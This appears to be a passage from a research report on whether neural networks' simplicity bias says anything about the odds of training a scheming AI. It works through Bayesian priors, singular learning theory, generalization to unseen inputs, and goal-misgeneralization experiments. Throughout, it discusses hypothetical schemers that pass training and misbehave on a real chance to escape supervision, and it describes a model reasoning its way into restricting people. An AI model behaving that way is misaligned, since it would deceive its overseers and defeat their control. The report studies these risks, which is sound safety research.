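The simplicity results suggest that networks have a strong bias, but not which model it favours, so they don't fit well as either weak evidence about scheming or no evidence at all. No evidence would leave the odds of scheming unchanged, while weak evidence might multiply them by 1.5, raising a probability of 10% to about 14%. Suppose instead that the bias either multiplies the odds by ten or divides them by ten. Starting from 10%, the probability would be about 53% in the first case and 1% in the second.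 Giving the two cases equal weight produces 27%, or 73% when starting from 90%. Unless the starting figure already allowed for it, a strong bias of unknown direction should therefore pull a confident estimate towards the middle. However, giving the cases equal weight is another use of the principle of indifference, so a strict critic of counting arguments could reject that step too.

Belrose thinks the remaining probability of scheming is low, and asked why anyone would single out scheming as a hypothesis. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay thought it was reason enough that job-seekers and politicians often misrepresent their motives. Someone objected that the question at issue is whether AI will develop similar reasoning. The reply was that developers will train AI systems directly on tasks that reward planning towards a result, and that this is enough to take the possibility seriously.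 Another participant thought Hubinger's reasoning was substantially wrong in practice but guessed that his final estimate was off by only a factor of about three. Some reasons for middling estimates don't depend on simplicity, such as Carlsmith's hazy argument, although Belrose and Pope would reject that too.

The 2026 post leans towards a third answer, that we may know too little about how training selects goals to give a single probability. A commenter objected with a bet about a world whose fate doesn't affect us. You win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone there, and pay one cent if it does. The commenter argued that nearly everyone would accept, and so must have some probability in mind. But accepting shows only that someone puts the chance of survival above about 1 in 100 billion, which hardly narrows the range of possible probabilities.

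The author admitted to having some implied probabilities, but was unwilling to bet at near-even odds and became more willing as the odds got more extreme. This amounts to holding a range of probabilities. Someone whose range for scheming runs from 2% to 40% would pay up to two cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a model turns out to be a schemer, wouldn't sell one for less than 40 cents, and wouldn't trade at prices in between.

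Giving a range for the probability of scheming seems more defensible than calling it undefined. A laboratory trains a model with a particular architecture, data and procedure, so whether that process tends to produce schemers is a definite question. The chance that a goal drawn "at random" leads to scheming, by contrast, is undefined until someone says how to draw it. Without either simplicity argument, we have little basis for an estimate as low as 0.1% or as high as 80%, and the range will stay wide until evidence from trained models narrows it.

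## Whether the results say anything about inputs absent from training

If a schemer and an aligned model behave the same way on every training input, the prior is the most likely source of a difference between them, because it also covers inputs absent from training. The small-network results matter here only if the prior is informative about behavior on unusual inputs, such as a real chance to escape supervision.

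### Why the training data cancels

Suppose training amounts to drawing parameters at random until the network gets every example in a training set S right. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of ending up with a function f:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S)

Mingard and colleagues use this formula for their Bayesian sampler. P(S|f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 if it gets any wrong. P(S) is the combined volume of all the functions that fit. If f1 and f2 both fit, each has its own volume divided by the same P(S), so

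P(f1|S) / P(f2|S) = P(f1) / P(f2).

For example, suppose f1 has a volume of 10^(−20), f2 has a volume of 10^(−23), and all the functions that fit the training data have a total volume of 10^(−18). Training raises the probability of f1 to 1% and that of f2 to 0.001%, but f1 is still a thousand times as probable as f2. A billion more examples that both functions get right would raise both probabilities further but leave their ratio unchanged. The same holds if we replace f1 with all the schemers that fit the data and f2 with all the aligned models that fit it, using the total volume of each class.

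The cancellation is exact when a function either fits the data or doesn't. Language models get a graded score, so the amount of data can matter even when two solutions have equal loss. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses singular learning theory to compare the regions of parameter space around two solutions. After n examples, and ignoring smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds between the regions is n times the difference in loss plus log n times the difference in learning coefficient, the theory's measure of complexity. If the losses are equal, only the second term remains, and it grows with n. A solution whose coefficient is lower by 2 would be favored by a million to one after a thousand examples and a trillion to one after a million. More data leaves less room for error, so the usable part of each region shrinks, but more slowly around the simpler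 solution.

A simpler solution can even be favored over a slightly more accurate one until there is enough data. If its loss is worse by 0.001 per example and its coefficient is lower by 10, it stays favored until about 117,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a case where the simpler solution is misaligned and the more accurate one is aligned. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has estimated the coefficient of a schemer or of its aligned counterpart, so we don't know which of them more data would favor.

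### What an upper limit leaves open

Everything now depends on the ratio P(f1)/P(f2), and the Levin bound, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), only limits each of the two volumes from above. The seven-input perceptron shows how far a simple function can fall short of a more complicated one. Suppose its weights come uniformly from the range −1 to 1, and compare two functions:

| Function | Terms in its logical formula | What the weights must satisfy | Volume |
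|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first input | 1 | First weight positive and larger than the other six combined; the others negative | 1/645,120 |
| Output 1 only if the first input is on and the rest are off | 7 | First weight positive and the smallest in size; the others negative | 1/896 |

The function with the longer formula has 720 times the volume. Copying is simple to describe, but it requires one weight to outweigh all the others combined, which is rare.

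Simple patterns with low probability are common outside neural networks too. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) describes many of them and treats them as a weakness in the bound's predictive power. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) finds that, in several systems, the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. One of these systems is a seven-input perceptron with coarsely rounded weights, where the "inputs" in this sense are the weights. Simple inputs are scarce, so the outputs far below the bound can't have much probability in total.

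This is reassuring for predicting a random draw. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) reports the same pattern in sequences from a simple mathematical process: many individual outputs lie far below the bound, yet most of the probability at each level of complexity lies close to it. But people pick out an aligned model's function in advance by describing what they want, just as "copy the first input" was picked out above by its short description, rather than drawing it at random. It could therefore be one of the functions far below the bound.

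### What the experiments count as one function

Measuring volumes directly would avoid this problem, and the experiments with seven yes-or-no inputs do so for the most common functions. Their tables list all 128 possible inputs. When a network trains on 64 of them, the prior still assigns a probability to each way of filling in the other 64. But those 64 are chosen at random, so nearly all of them closely resemble some training input. A schemer's opportunities would be more like a whole region of the table that is absent from training.

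A language model's table is also far too long to list. Its inputs are strings of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, strings of only ten tokens. A computer that had checked a trillion of these every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in 10^17.

The image studies handle this problem by grouping functions according to the labels they give to about 100 held-out images. Mingard and colleagues call this a "coarse-graining". Each measured probability is therefore the total for all functions that give the same labels. The held-out images come from the same collection as the training images, so a schemer and an aligned model that differ only on inputs unlike the training data would be in the same group. The measurement would give their combined volume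 but not how much belongs to each.

The comparison could use more held-out images or stranger ones. Using more takes far more computation, because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of samples required. A study that took a million training runs for 100 images would need about a trillion for 200. Using stranger images is feasible, but someone has to think of the right ones, which is easy for smudged digits and much harder for the situations in which a capable model might misbehave.

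### A flag that never changes in training

We can calculate exactly what a prior implies about an unseen input if the network is small enough. Take a single neuron with two inputs. The first, x, is −1 or 1. The second, t, is a flag that stays at −1 throughout training and may be +1 afterwards. The neuron outputs the sign of

w·x + v·t + b,

where w, v and b come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In training, the output must equal x.

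With the flag at −1, the neuron outputs the sign of w·x + (b − v), which equals x for both values of x exactly when w > |b − v|. With the flag at +1, the term in brackets becomes b + v, so the neuron still outputs x if w > |b + v|, but gives the same answer for both values of x if |b + v| > w. It can never output −x, because that would require a negative w, and only a positive w fits the training data.

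The probabilities follow from geometry. The terms b − v and b + v are independent, and each has variance 2. Dividing them by √2 gives them variance 1, and independent normal numbers with equal variance favour no direction, so the probability of a condition is the share of all directions that satisfy it. The training condition selects a wedge that extends arctan(1/√2), about 35.3°, to either side of the w-axis. That is arctan(1/√2)/π of a full circle, or 19.6%. Adding the condition w > |b + v| turns the wedge into a pyramid with a square base and its tip at the origin. By the standard formula for solid angles, the pyramid takes up arcsin(1/3)/π of all directions, or 10.8%. The share of the fitting volume that still outputs x is therefore

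arcsin(1/3) / arctan(1/√2) ≈ 0.55.

The remaining 45% divides equally between "always 1" and "always −1".

So the prior does give some information about the unseen flag. Before training, the neuron would output x with the flag at +1 in 19.6% of draws. Fitting the training data raises this to 55%, because the neurons that fit tend to have a large w, and a large w also makes the neuron more likely to output x when the flag changes.

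However, the answer depends on how we write the flag down. If it is 0 in training and 1 afterwards, the training condition is w > |b| and the later one is w > |b + v|, and the share rises to about 61%. More generally, if the flag goes from 0 to k, the share is 1 − (2/π)·arctan(k/√2). It also depends on the architecture. Suppose we add a fourth weight, u, which multiplies x·t. The neuron then responds to x with strength w − u in training and w + u afterwards. These two strengths are independent, so the training data no longer tells us anything about what happens when the flag changes:

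| Version of the neuron | Still outputs x | Outputs a constant | Outputs −x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag goes from −1 to +1 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Flag goes from 0 to 1 | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Flag goes from 0 to 0.1 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Flag goes from 0 to 10 | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Flag goes from −1 to +1, with an extra weight on x·t | 25% | 50% | 25% |

All five neurons fit the same training task perfectly. This example is an illustration, not a model of scheming, because the neuron has no goals or understanding of what the flag means, and giving a constant answer is very different from waiting for an opportunity. But if the choice between two ordinary ways of coding a flag can change the result for a single neuron, it would be surprising if the behavior favored by a large model's prior didn't depend on such details.

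### Weights that training cannot test

The calculation so far assumes random sampling, but gradient descent can give a different result for the same neuron. If the flag is always 0 in training, its weight v has no effect on the output, so plain gradient descent leaves v at its random starting value. Adding weight decay shrinks v towards zero, so the neuron still outputs x when the flag changes.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in real image classifiers. The corners of MNIST's digit images are always black, which the network receives as zeros, so the weights attached to those pixels never affect its answers in training. Bayesian sampling leaves these weights as random as they were at the start, while ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them close to zero. The difference has no effect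 on normal digits, but if noise brightens the corners, the sampled networks multiply it by random weights and pass the result to the next layer.

Bayesian sampling and ordinary training can perform very differently on inputs unlike the training data. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, a Bayesian average over sampled networks was more than five percentage points more accurate than ordinary training, but on heavily pixelated versions it got 44% right and ordinary training got 69%. Mingard and colleagues found that training and Bayesian sampling matched closely on held-out images similar to the training images. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the two would match on unfamiliar inputs. They might still match if training used no weight penalty, because weights that the training data doesn't affect would then keep their random starting values, but experiments on familiar images can't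 establish whether the match extends to unfamiliar ones.

If the flag is instead −1 in training, each step of gradient descent changes v and b by equal and opposite amounts, so b + v, the term that matters once the flag changes, stays at its starting value. With the usual loss for classification, w keeps growing as training continues. The neuron will therefore output x in almost every run if training lasts long enough or starts from small enough weights, compared with 55% under random sampling.

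### Networks with part of the input space missing

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of gap in larger networks. The researchers trained networks on yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and −1, but left out a region of the input space. In one version, a single input stays frozen during training, like the flag. With 15 inputs and one of them frozen, 16,384 input combinations never appear in training, so 2^16,384 yes-or-no functions agree on all the training data. The researchers write that "all bets are off for generalization" in the missing region, but they found a pattern in what the networks do there.

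The networks tended towards the fit of lowest *degree*, meaning the one that multiplies as few inputs together as possible. Abbe and colleagues proved versions of this for some simplified networks and found it experimentally in a transformer. This tendency helps in the case of a frozen flag, because the lowest-degree fit ignores the flag. A function that behaves differently when the flag is on has to multiply the flag by other inputs, or at least add a term for it.

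But a real opportunity to escape supervision probably wouldn't come with its own flag. It would be a new combination of familiar elements, such as a password, an unattended server and a long gap between checks, each of which could appear in training separately. Another task is closer to this. The correct output is the product of two inputs, and training leaves out only the case where both are −1. The lowest-degree fit is the sum of the two inputs minus 1. This is right in the other three cases but gives −3 in the missing one, where the right answer is 1. The transformer learned something very close to this sum, so it got the missing case wrong even though each input had often been −1 in training.

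*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change of architecture can reverse the result. On the same two-input task, an ordinary transformer got 100% of the seen inputs right and 0% of the unseen ones. The researchers then added a *mask*, an adjustable table that influences which parts of the input the network combines, and initially set it to favour the combination the task requires. With the same training data, the masked transformer got 100% right on both. The researchers had to know the intended rule to choose the mask, which makes the method hard to apply to anything as vague as good behaviour.

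They also tried building the same preference into the transformer's ordinary starting weights, but accuracy on unseen inputs in the two-input task was still 0%. They say training erased the preference. A preference in the starting weights need not survive training, so randomly drawn parameters may not predict how a trained model behaves.

How the inputs are coded also matters in these networks. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, extended the work to inputs with more than two values. When they represented the values as evenly spaced points on a circle, a simplified network with random, fixed features still learned the lowest-degree fit. When they used plain integers, such networks and transformers sometimes learned something else. In one example, the correct answer is always 1 and one input is frozen at 1 during training. The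 lowest-degree fit is the constant 1, but the simplified network converges to 2/5 of the frozen input plus 3/5. This equals 1 throughout training but falls to 1/5 if the frozen input changes to −1.

### When the intended pattern carries over

Still, networks often extend the pattern their designers intended to inputs outside their training data, sometimes over surprisingly large gaps. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports on a transformer that learned to output 1 only if all of its 20 inputs were 1. In training, the last five inputs were always 1, so it could have ignored them. When the researchers put a 0 among those five, it gave the right answer every time. The lowest-degree rule fails to predict this. The length of the shortest program in a language designed to resemble a transformer's operations does predict it, because "check that every input is 1" is shorter in that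 language than a rule that treats the last five inputs differently.

The best reply to the sceptic is that a measure of simplicity fitted to the architecture correctly predicted what a network would do on inputs it had never seen. The neuron with the flag also slightly supports this reply, since fitting the training data made it much more likely to go on copying x. If a large model's prior works similarly, knowing which patterns are simple for the model would help us predict its behaviour far outside its training data.

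Some apparent leaps beyond the training data rely on indirect evidence in that data. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes small transformers that had to learn a rule while training never scored their answers for one entry in the rule's table. They reliably recovered the missing entry when they applied the rule over several steps, so that a wrong guess could spoil later answers that training did score. Without those extra steps, they never recovered it. Training data can therefore provide evidence about cases it doesn't directly include. Similar indirect effects might expose some schemers, but not one that behaves exactly like a non-schemer throughout training.

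We can apply these results to a real chance to escape supervision only if we assume that the network extends the intended pattern, and not another that has agreed with it so far. The transformer that checked all 20 inputs was extending a rule about the inputs themselves. But as Byrnes argued, a capable schemer would also do well on ordinary problems it has never seen, so success on those doesn't show which pattern a model is extending. Similarly, an agent that heads right looks like one that seeks coins until someone moves the coin.

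We also have to assume that the model processes the opportunity much as it processed situations in training. In the neuron, a change of 0.1 in the flag almost never mattered, while a change of 10 nearly always did. For a large model, the size of the change depends on the features it has learned. If those features clearly separate a real opportunity from an exercise, and the model combines that knowledge with everything else it is doing, then it is more like the neuron with the extra weight, whose good behaviour in training was no guide to its behaviour on new inputs.

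Then training has to preserve whatever preference the prior had. In the flag example, weight decay did better than that by removing the neuron's dependence on the flag entirely. In the transformers with specially chosen starting weights, training erased a helpful preference. Which result is the better guide to a large model may depend on whether the model's training ever changes the weights that respond to real opportunities.

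Finally, the pattern has to hold on the particular inputs that matter, not just on most new inputs. An image classifier that is right on 99.9% of unfamiliar photographs is good, but a model that behaves well in 99.9% of unfamiliar situations could be either an aligned model that is slightly unreliable or a schemer that misbehaves in the other 0.1% because those are its real opportunities. We can't tell these apart from an average over new inputs, however many it covers, unless someone also checks what the failures have in common.

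## Whether a goal can be read from an input-output function

Suppose someone could list a model's output for every possible input, including every real chance to escape supervision. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, the list determines the model's goal. If a goal is part of the procedure that produces the behaviour, two models with identical lists could have different goals, and a prior over functions couldn't favour one model over the other.

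### Goals as patterns of behaviour

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope defend the behavioural view, which they call *goal reductionism*. On this view, a network learns many habits that particular situations trigger, and people may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal. The opposing view, *goal realism*, is that an underlying goal explains the habits. Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario, and that even if it could, the change would have "zero practical consequences".

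On this view, a prior over complete functions is already a prior over goals. One would go through all the possible tables of outputs, pick out those that show a given goal, and add up their volumes:

P(goal) = the sum of P(f) over every function f that shows the goal.

Reductionism doesn't rule out scheming, since a schemer still acts differently from an aligned model when it gets a real opportunity. But under reductionism, whether a model is a schemer depends on how it behaves on unusual inputs.

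Belrose and Pope illustrate their view with a frog that the philosopher Jerry Fodor discussed. The frog snaps at flies, and in its surroundings small black dots are usually flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about whether the frog aims at flies or at dots, and he attacked the theory of natural selection because selection couldn't settle which. Belrose and Pope reply that no such precise fact exists, and that evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to meet.

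That seems a good answer to Fodor, but it is less reassuring about schemers. We can dangle a black pellet in front of the frog and see what it does. If it snaps, "catching flies" was a poor summary of its behaviour, and we can say so without supposing a hidden fact about its mind. A schemer's first real opportunity is like the pellet, because what the schemer does then could show that our summary of its behaviour was poor too.

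Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit objective inside a system need not be the system's goal. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes operation plans, a classifier estimates the chance that each leads to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's behaviour depends on what the language model tends to propose as well as on the classifier. If the language model proposes an enormous number of plans, they expect the system to find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and wouldn't give blackmail an especially low estimate.

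The example shows that finding something called an "objective" inside a system isn't enough to tell us how the system will behave. But Belrose and Pope predicted the endless cleaning because they knew how the planner works. Someone who had only seen the planner choose among ten proposals would have had little reason to expect it. So knowing the mechanism can be useful even to someone who thinks goals are only patterns of behaviour.

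### Goals as part of an algorithm

Realism is easiest to picture as a general planner with a slot for the goal, where changing the goal redirects everything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce this design, because it is inefficient. A planner that could serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present one, while a specialised system can take shortcuts. This argument is strong for systems with one task, but weaker for a language model that gets a new instruction in every conversation, since such a model already has to serve many goals.

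In the 2024 dispute over counting arguments, Hubinger said that a valid argument has to count algorithms, not functions. Belrose suspected that Hubinger said this because he believed there are objective facts about which algorithm a network runs, where an algorithm is something like a Turing machine or a circuit of logic gates. On this view, algorithms can be counted separately from both the networks and their functions. Belrose thought there was only a 40 to 50% chance that Hubinger held this view, but rejected every part of the view itself.

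Hubinger could avoid some of this by counting parameter settings, which he said he would be happy to do. But he would still have to sort the settings into schemers and aligned models. Sorting them by behaviour would use Belrose and Pope's notion of a goal, while sorting them by mechanism would require a way to tell which mechanism each setting contains.

### Which algorithm does a network run?

The best formal support for realism comes from *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which says that a network implements an algorithm if the two respond in the same way to changes in their internal states. In one example, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair, stores the two results and compares them. To test whether a network does this, a researcher finds the activity that seems to store "the first pair matches",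 replaces it with the activity from a different input, and checks whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm. Because the input-output table doesn't include the results of such interventions, the test can distinguish between mechanisms that have the same table.

The difficulty is in translating between the network's activity and the algorithm's states. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, they perfectly matched language models with random parameters to an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". These models were untrained and couldn't do the task.

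Allowing only linear translations removes the problem, but there is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that, as training went on, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match. This suggests that training builds something that resembles the algorithm, though the resemblance is a matter of degree.

Stricter rules don't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux and colleagues tested two rival algorithms on their small XOR network, and both passed the intervention test perfectly. Their other method starts from sub-networks. With that method, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. More than one explanation remained even when they preferred the simplest.

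Training one network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations found, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Large models use the same parameters for a huge number of tasks, so their mechanisms might be easier to pin down, but networks this small can't show whether they are. For now, Belrose's doubt about a single objective algorithm looks reasonable, but that doesn't make all claims about mechanisms equally good. If removing one signal reliably changes what a model does, that is useful to know whichever larger algorithm we think the signal belongs to.

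### One function, several mechanisms

P(f) adds up the volumes of all the mechanisms that compute f, so it can't show which mechanism a network has. This is a limitation if goals do depend on mechanisms.

Take a chain of two neurons whose input x is −1 or 1. The first neuron multiplies x by a weight, the second multiplies the result by another weight, and the output is the sign of the final number. The chain copies x if both weights are positive. It also copies x if both are negative, because the second neuron then undoes the first one's reversal. If each weight comes independently and uniformly from the range shown, the volumes are:

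| Range of the weights | Copies without reversing | Copies by reversing twice | P(copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 3 | 9/16 | 1/16 | 5/8 |
| −3 to 1 | 1/16 | 9/16 | 5/8 |

P(copy) is the same in both rows, but nine in ten copying networks use one mechanism in the first row and the other in the second. P(copy) therefore doesn't show which mechanism a copying network is likely to use. Nobody would call the two mechanisms different goals, but the same problem arises for any function that more than one mechanism can compute.

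Two networks with the same outputs can start to differ when their parameters change, so their mechanisms can matter even to a reductionist who cares only about outputs. The single neuron from the start of the report copies its input when w = 1 and b = −0.5, and also when w = 2 and b = −1.8. If b falls by 0.3 in each case, the neuron still copies its input with the first setting but always outputs 0 with the second.

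Developers often change a model's parameters, by training it further or by rounding the parameters to save memory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that such compression tends to trade some performance for lower complexity, and that people can easily undo current safety training. Two models with identical input-output tables could therefore respond very differently to the same update. Belrose and Pope could fairly count "after further training" among the scenarios in which behaviour might differ. But then the behaviour that defines a goal includes more than the function f, and P(f) doesn't cover the rest.

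Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mainly discuss a different case, in which networks with equal training scores solve the task in different ways and so behave differently on new inputs. These networks have different complete functions, so a prior over complete functions could in principle distinguish them, although their training scores can't. They conclude that testing alone can't show that a widely used general system is safe, and that researchers have to understand how training data shapes a model's internal structure. I think that is right for schemers in particular, since a schemer would try to pass the tests.

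### What singular learning theory could measure

Singular learning theory can be used to study the solution that training found, whereas P(f) combines all solutions with the same outputs. The theory's learning coefficient describes how quickly the volume of acceptable parameters around a solution shrinks as the allowed error falls. Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, gives Filan a simple example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). If the error grows as the sum of ten squared parameters, the coefficient is 5, and if only eight of the parameters affect the error, it is 4. Reducing the allowed error by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume by a factor of 10^10 in the first case and 10^8 in the second.

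The coefficient can differ between mechanisms that compute the same function. Murfet and Troiani (2025) showed this in *Programs as Singularities* for Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers. They let each instruction in a machine's program go wrong with some small probability and examined the effect on its output. One of their machines checks whether a string of letters contains an A. Its program has 30 possible single errors, and 24 of them never changed the answer in the short runs they studied. A machine that corrects its own errors has more errors that leave its output unchanged than a fragile machine with the same outputs, so Bayesian inference can assign it a higher probability.

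This preference is for robustness rather than brevity. Murfet told Filan that the bias is "not description length", and that short instructions are no good if nobody can carry them out reliably. Hubinger counts the bits in a description, so he may be measuring the wrong thing. It's hard to say whether this correction makes scheming more or less likely. A schemer's goal may be robust, since many other goals would work just as well in training, but its way of recognising real opportunities may be fragile, because it would lose reward if it mistook a test for an opportunity.

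Murfet thinks both sides of the dispute are partly right. Theories about short programs were a good reason to run experiments, but some people took them too seriously as descriptions of how networks learn.

Identifying a schemer with the theory would be difficult. The coefficient is a single number, and researchers can't tell from it what a mechanism is for. In the Turing machine work, the result also depends on which universal machine runs the program. For example, Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that looks up part of the answer in a table, which hides any structure in the part of the program it skips. A real network's architecture fixes the parameter space, so researchers wouldn't have to choose a universal machine, but they would still have to interpret what they measure.

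No one has proved that SGD prefers the same solutions as Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one encouraging case where small transformers first approached a general solution with a low coefficient, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. Murfet hopes researchers will develop further measures that show which learned structures persist when the data changes. Such measures would be more useful here than P(f), but he says the work is at an early stage.

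### From the next token to a course of action

A language model's input-output function takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. The model's behavior comes from choosing a token, adding it to the text and applying the function again, perhaps thousands of times. So even a complete prior over next-token functions is a prior over single steps.

The difference matters for the argument that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. For example, the function x → 2x mod 1 doubles a number and drops the whole-number part. If we join the ends of the interval from 0 to 1 into a circle, the function is smooth and moves nearby points only twice as far apart. But if we apply it repeatedly to two numbers that differ by one millionth, they differ by about a thousandth after ten steps. Applying it 20 times gives a function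 with a slope of 2^20, or 1,048,576, which stretches the original difference to about the length of the whole circle.

Small differences in next-token probabilities can also add up over a long answer. Suppose two prompts give next-token probabilities that overlap by at least 99.9% whenever the answers so far are identical. Over 1,000 tokens, the answers could still diverge with a probability of up to 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A bias towards smooth next-token functions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will behave similarly in a test and when it has a real opportunity.

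The conduct won't necessarily change much. Most differences in wording are harmless, and repeating a function can also shrink differences, as it does for x → x/2. Training that scores finished answers should discourage divergence where it lowers the score. But we can't simply extend the low-frequency argument from one step to a thousand. Belrose and Pope themselves list the long-term behaviour of agents built from language models as an open question.

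Program length survives repetition much better. A program that applies f a thousand times needs only the program for f, a loop and the number 1,000, which takes about ten bits. In general,

K(f applied n times) ≤ K(f) + log2(n) + a small overhead.

If a next-token function has a short program, the rule that generates whole answers has one too. This guarantee doesn't extend to Lempel-Ziv complexity, the measure used in the small-network experiments. For example, if we apply the doubling function repeatedly, starting at the fractional part of π, and write 1 whenever the number is in the upper half of the interval and 0 otherwise, we get the binary digits of π. A short program can generate these digits, but a compression program can't shorten them.

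The bound holds for the aligned model as well as the schemer, so it doesn't show which has the shorter program. It therefore doesn't favour Hubinger's argument from program length over Belrose and Pope's argument from smoothness. A network's prior also may not follow program length.

### Reasoning about one's own goals

A model that works through long tasks in text can reason about what it is doing. For example, it might sort product reviews to find the genuine ones so that it can judge the product for a user. Checking what each step is for helps it avoid wasted work. This chain of purposes will usually end at the user's request, but the same checking could lead the model to reason about why it follows such requests. Training has given it a tendency to follow them but may not have given it a clear reason to.

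Some alignment researchers worry that a model might consider situations far outside its training, such as what "avoid harm" would require of someone who ran the world, and conclude that it should restrict people for their own safety. If it can store conclusions between tasks, reaching this one once might be enough to change how it behaves later. Even a model that did not scheme in training, and behaved well for the reasons its trainers intended, could later reinterpret those reasons in this way.

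Training on long tasks penalises a model for abandoning its assigned task, but once the model stops doing so in training, there is nothing left to penalise. Its resistance to changing goals may then be only as strong as the training situations required. Developers could deliberately provoke reasoning that might change the model's goals during training and correct the results, but they couldn't cover every line of thought. Still, a model with good habits may well reach good conclusions, as decent people usually do when they reflect on their values. In 2025 the evidence that reflection changes a model's goals was mostly anecdotal, so I would treat this as a plausible route to misbehaviour without estimating its probability.

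A reductionist can accept all of this, because the next-token function already determines how likely the model is to reach each conclusion. In that sense, the goal was already in the function's input-output table. But the relevant entries are for texts that the model would write itself, perhaps after thousands of tokens of reasoning unlike anything in its training, so its behavior on them depends on inductive bias. In practice, someone would probably have to let the model reason at length to observe that behavior.

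### If goals are only patterns of behaviour

If Belrose and Pope are right about goals, we would not need to know which of several mechanisms produced a fixed and complete function. We would still have to predict how further training might change the function, and the mechanism could matter for that.

We would also need a way to decide which functions count as scheming. A single output isn't enough to tell, since a model might refuse a request or copy a file either as part of aligned work or as part of an escape. The label depends on how the model acts over whole tasks and how its actions differ when it has a real opportunity to scheme. To calculate P(goal), we would therefore need the total volume of an enormous class of next-token functions, and we could identify the members of that class only by following each function through many steps. The experiments on small networks grouped functions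 by how well their outputs compress, but a scheming function and a non-scheming one can have equally compressible outputs.

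## What experiments on larger models show about learned goals

Nobody can add up the volumes of all the functions that count as scheming, but researchers can train a model in situations where two goals lead to the same behaviour, then test it in situations where they lead to different behaviour. For each such experiment, we can ask which goal the model learned and whether a measure of simplicity chosen beforehand would have predicted it. Choosing the measure beforehand matters because people can usually find some sense, afterwards, in which the learned goal was the simpler one.

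### Agents that went right

The coin experiment that Hubinger described is the best-known case. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Each level had a new layout, but in training the coin was always at the right end, so fetching the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

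An agent like this still often runs into the coin. In a later study of the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a program that moved and jumped rightwards at random got it in 55.5%. The small difference may come only from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues expected a network to learn a substitute goal when that goal relies on features that are simpler for it to represent, and cited Valle Pérez and colleagues' work on random networks. They didn't calculate the complexity of either goal, but most measures would probably rank always heading right as simpler than seeking the coin. An agent that always heads right can ignore the coin's position, so its program is shorter and its outputs depend less on its inputs. The CoinRun result therefore supports a preference for simplicity in general, but it can't show whether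 Hubinger's measure or Belrose and Pope's is better.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. "Find the yellow thing" and "find the diagonal line" are about equally short, so the length of an English description wouldn't have predicted this. A measure based on what the network has to compute might have predicted it, since a single pixel can reveal a colour but not a shape.

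In CoinRun, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. The bias was harder to remove in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to the corner. It still relied on location when the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner, until that region was quite large.

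So extra data can overcome a bias, though the amount needed varies. Langosco and colleagues could do this because they knew which levels to add. To do the same for a model that might be scheming, developers would need training situations that the model treats as real opportunities to act on its own goals.

### Simple rules that came first

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees on a small grid. Trees grow back faster when more of them are left, so the best policy is to chop sparingly when they are scarce. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it chopped almost at random, then it became good at chopping and cut down nearly every tree. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained and to chop when there were more.

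The agent learned "chop whenever you can" before it learned a more complex rule with a threshold. Simplicity could explain that order, but so could the training data. While the agent was still bad at chopping, its behaviour rarely made trees scarce, so it had little reason to learn restraint. Once trees became scarce, the data began to favour the more complex rule. The agent acted in 256 copies of the grid at once, but these were not separate training runs, so they don't show that the order is reliable.

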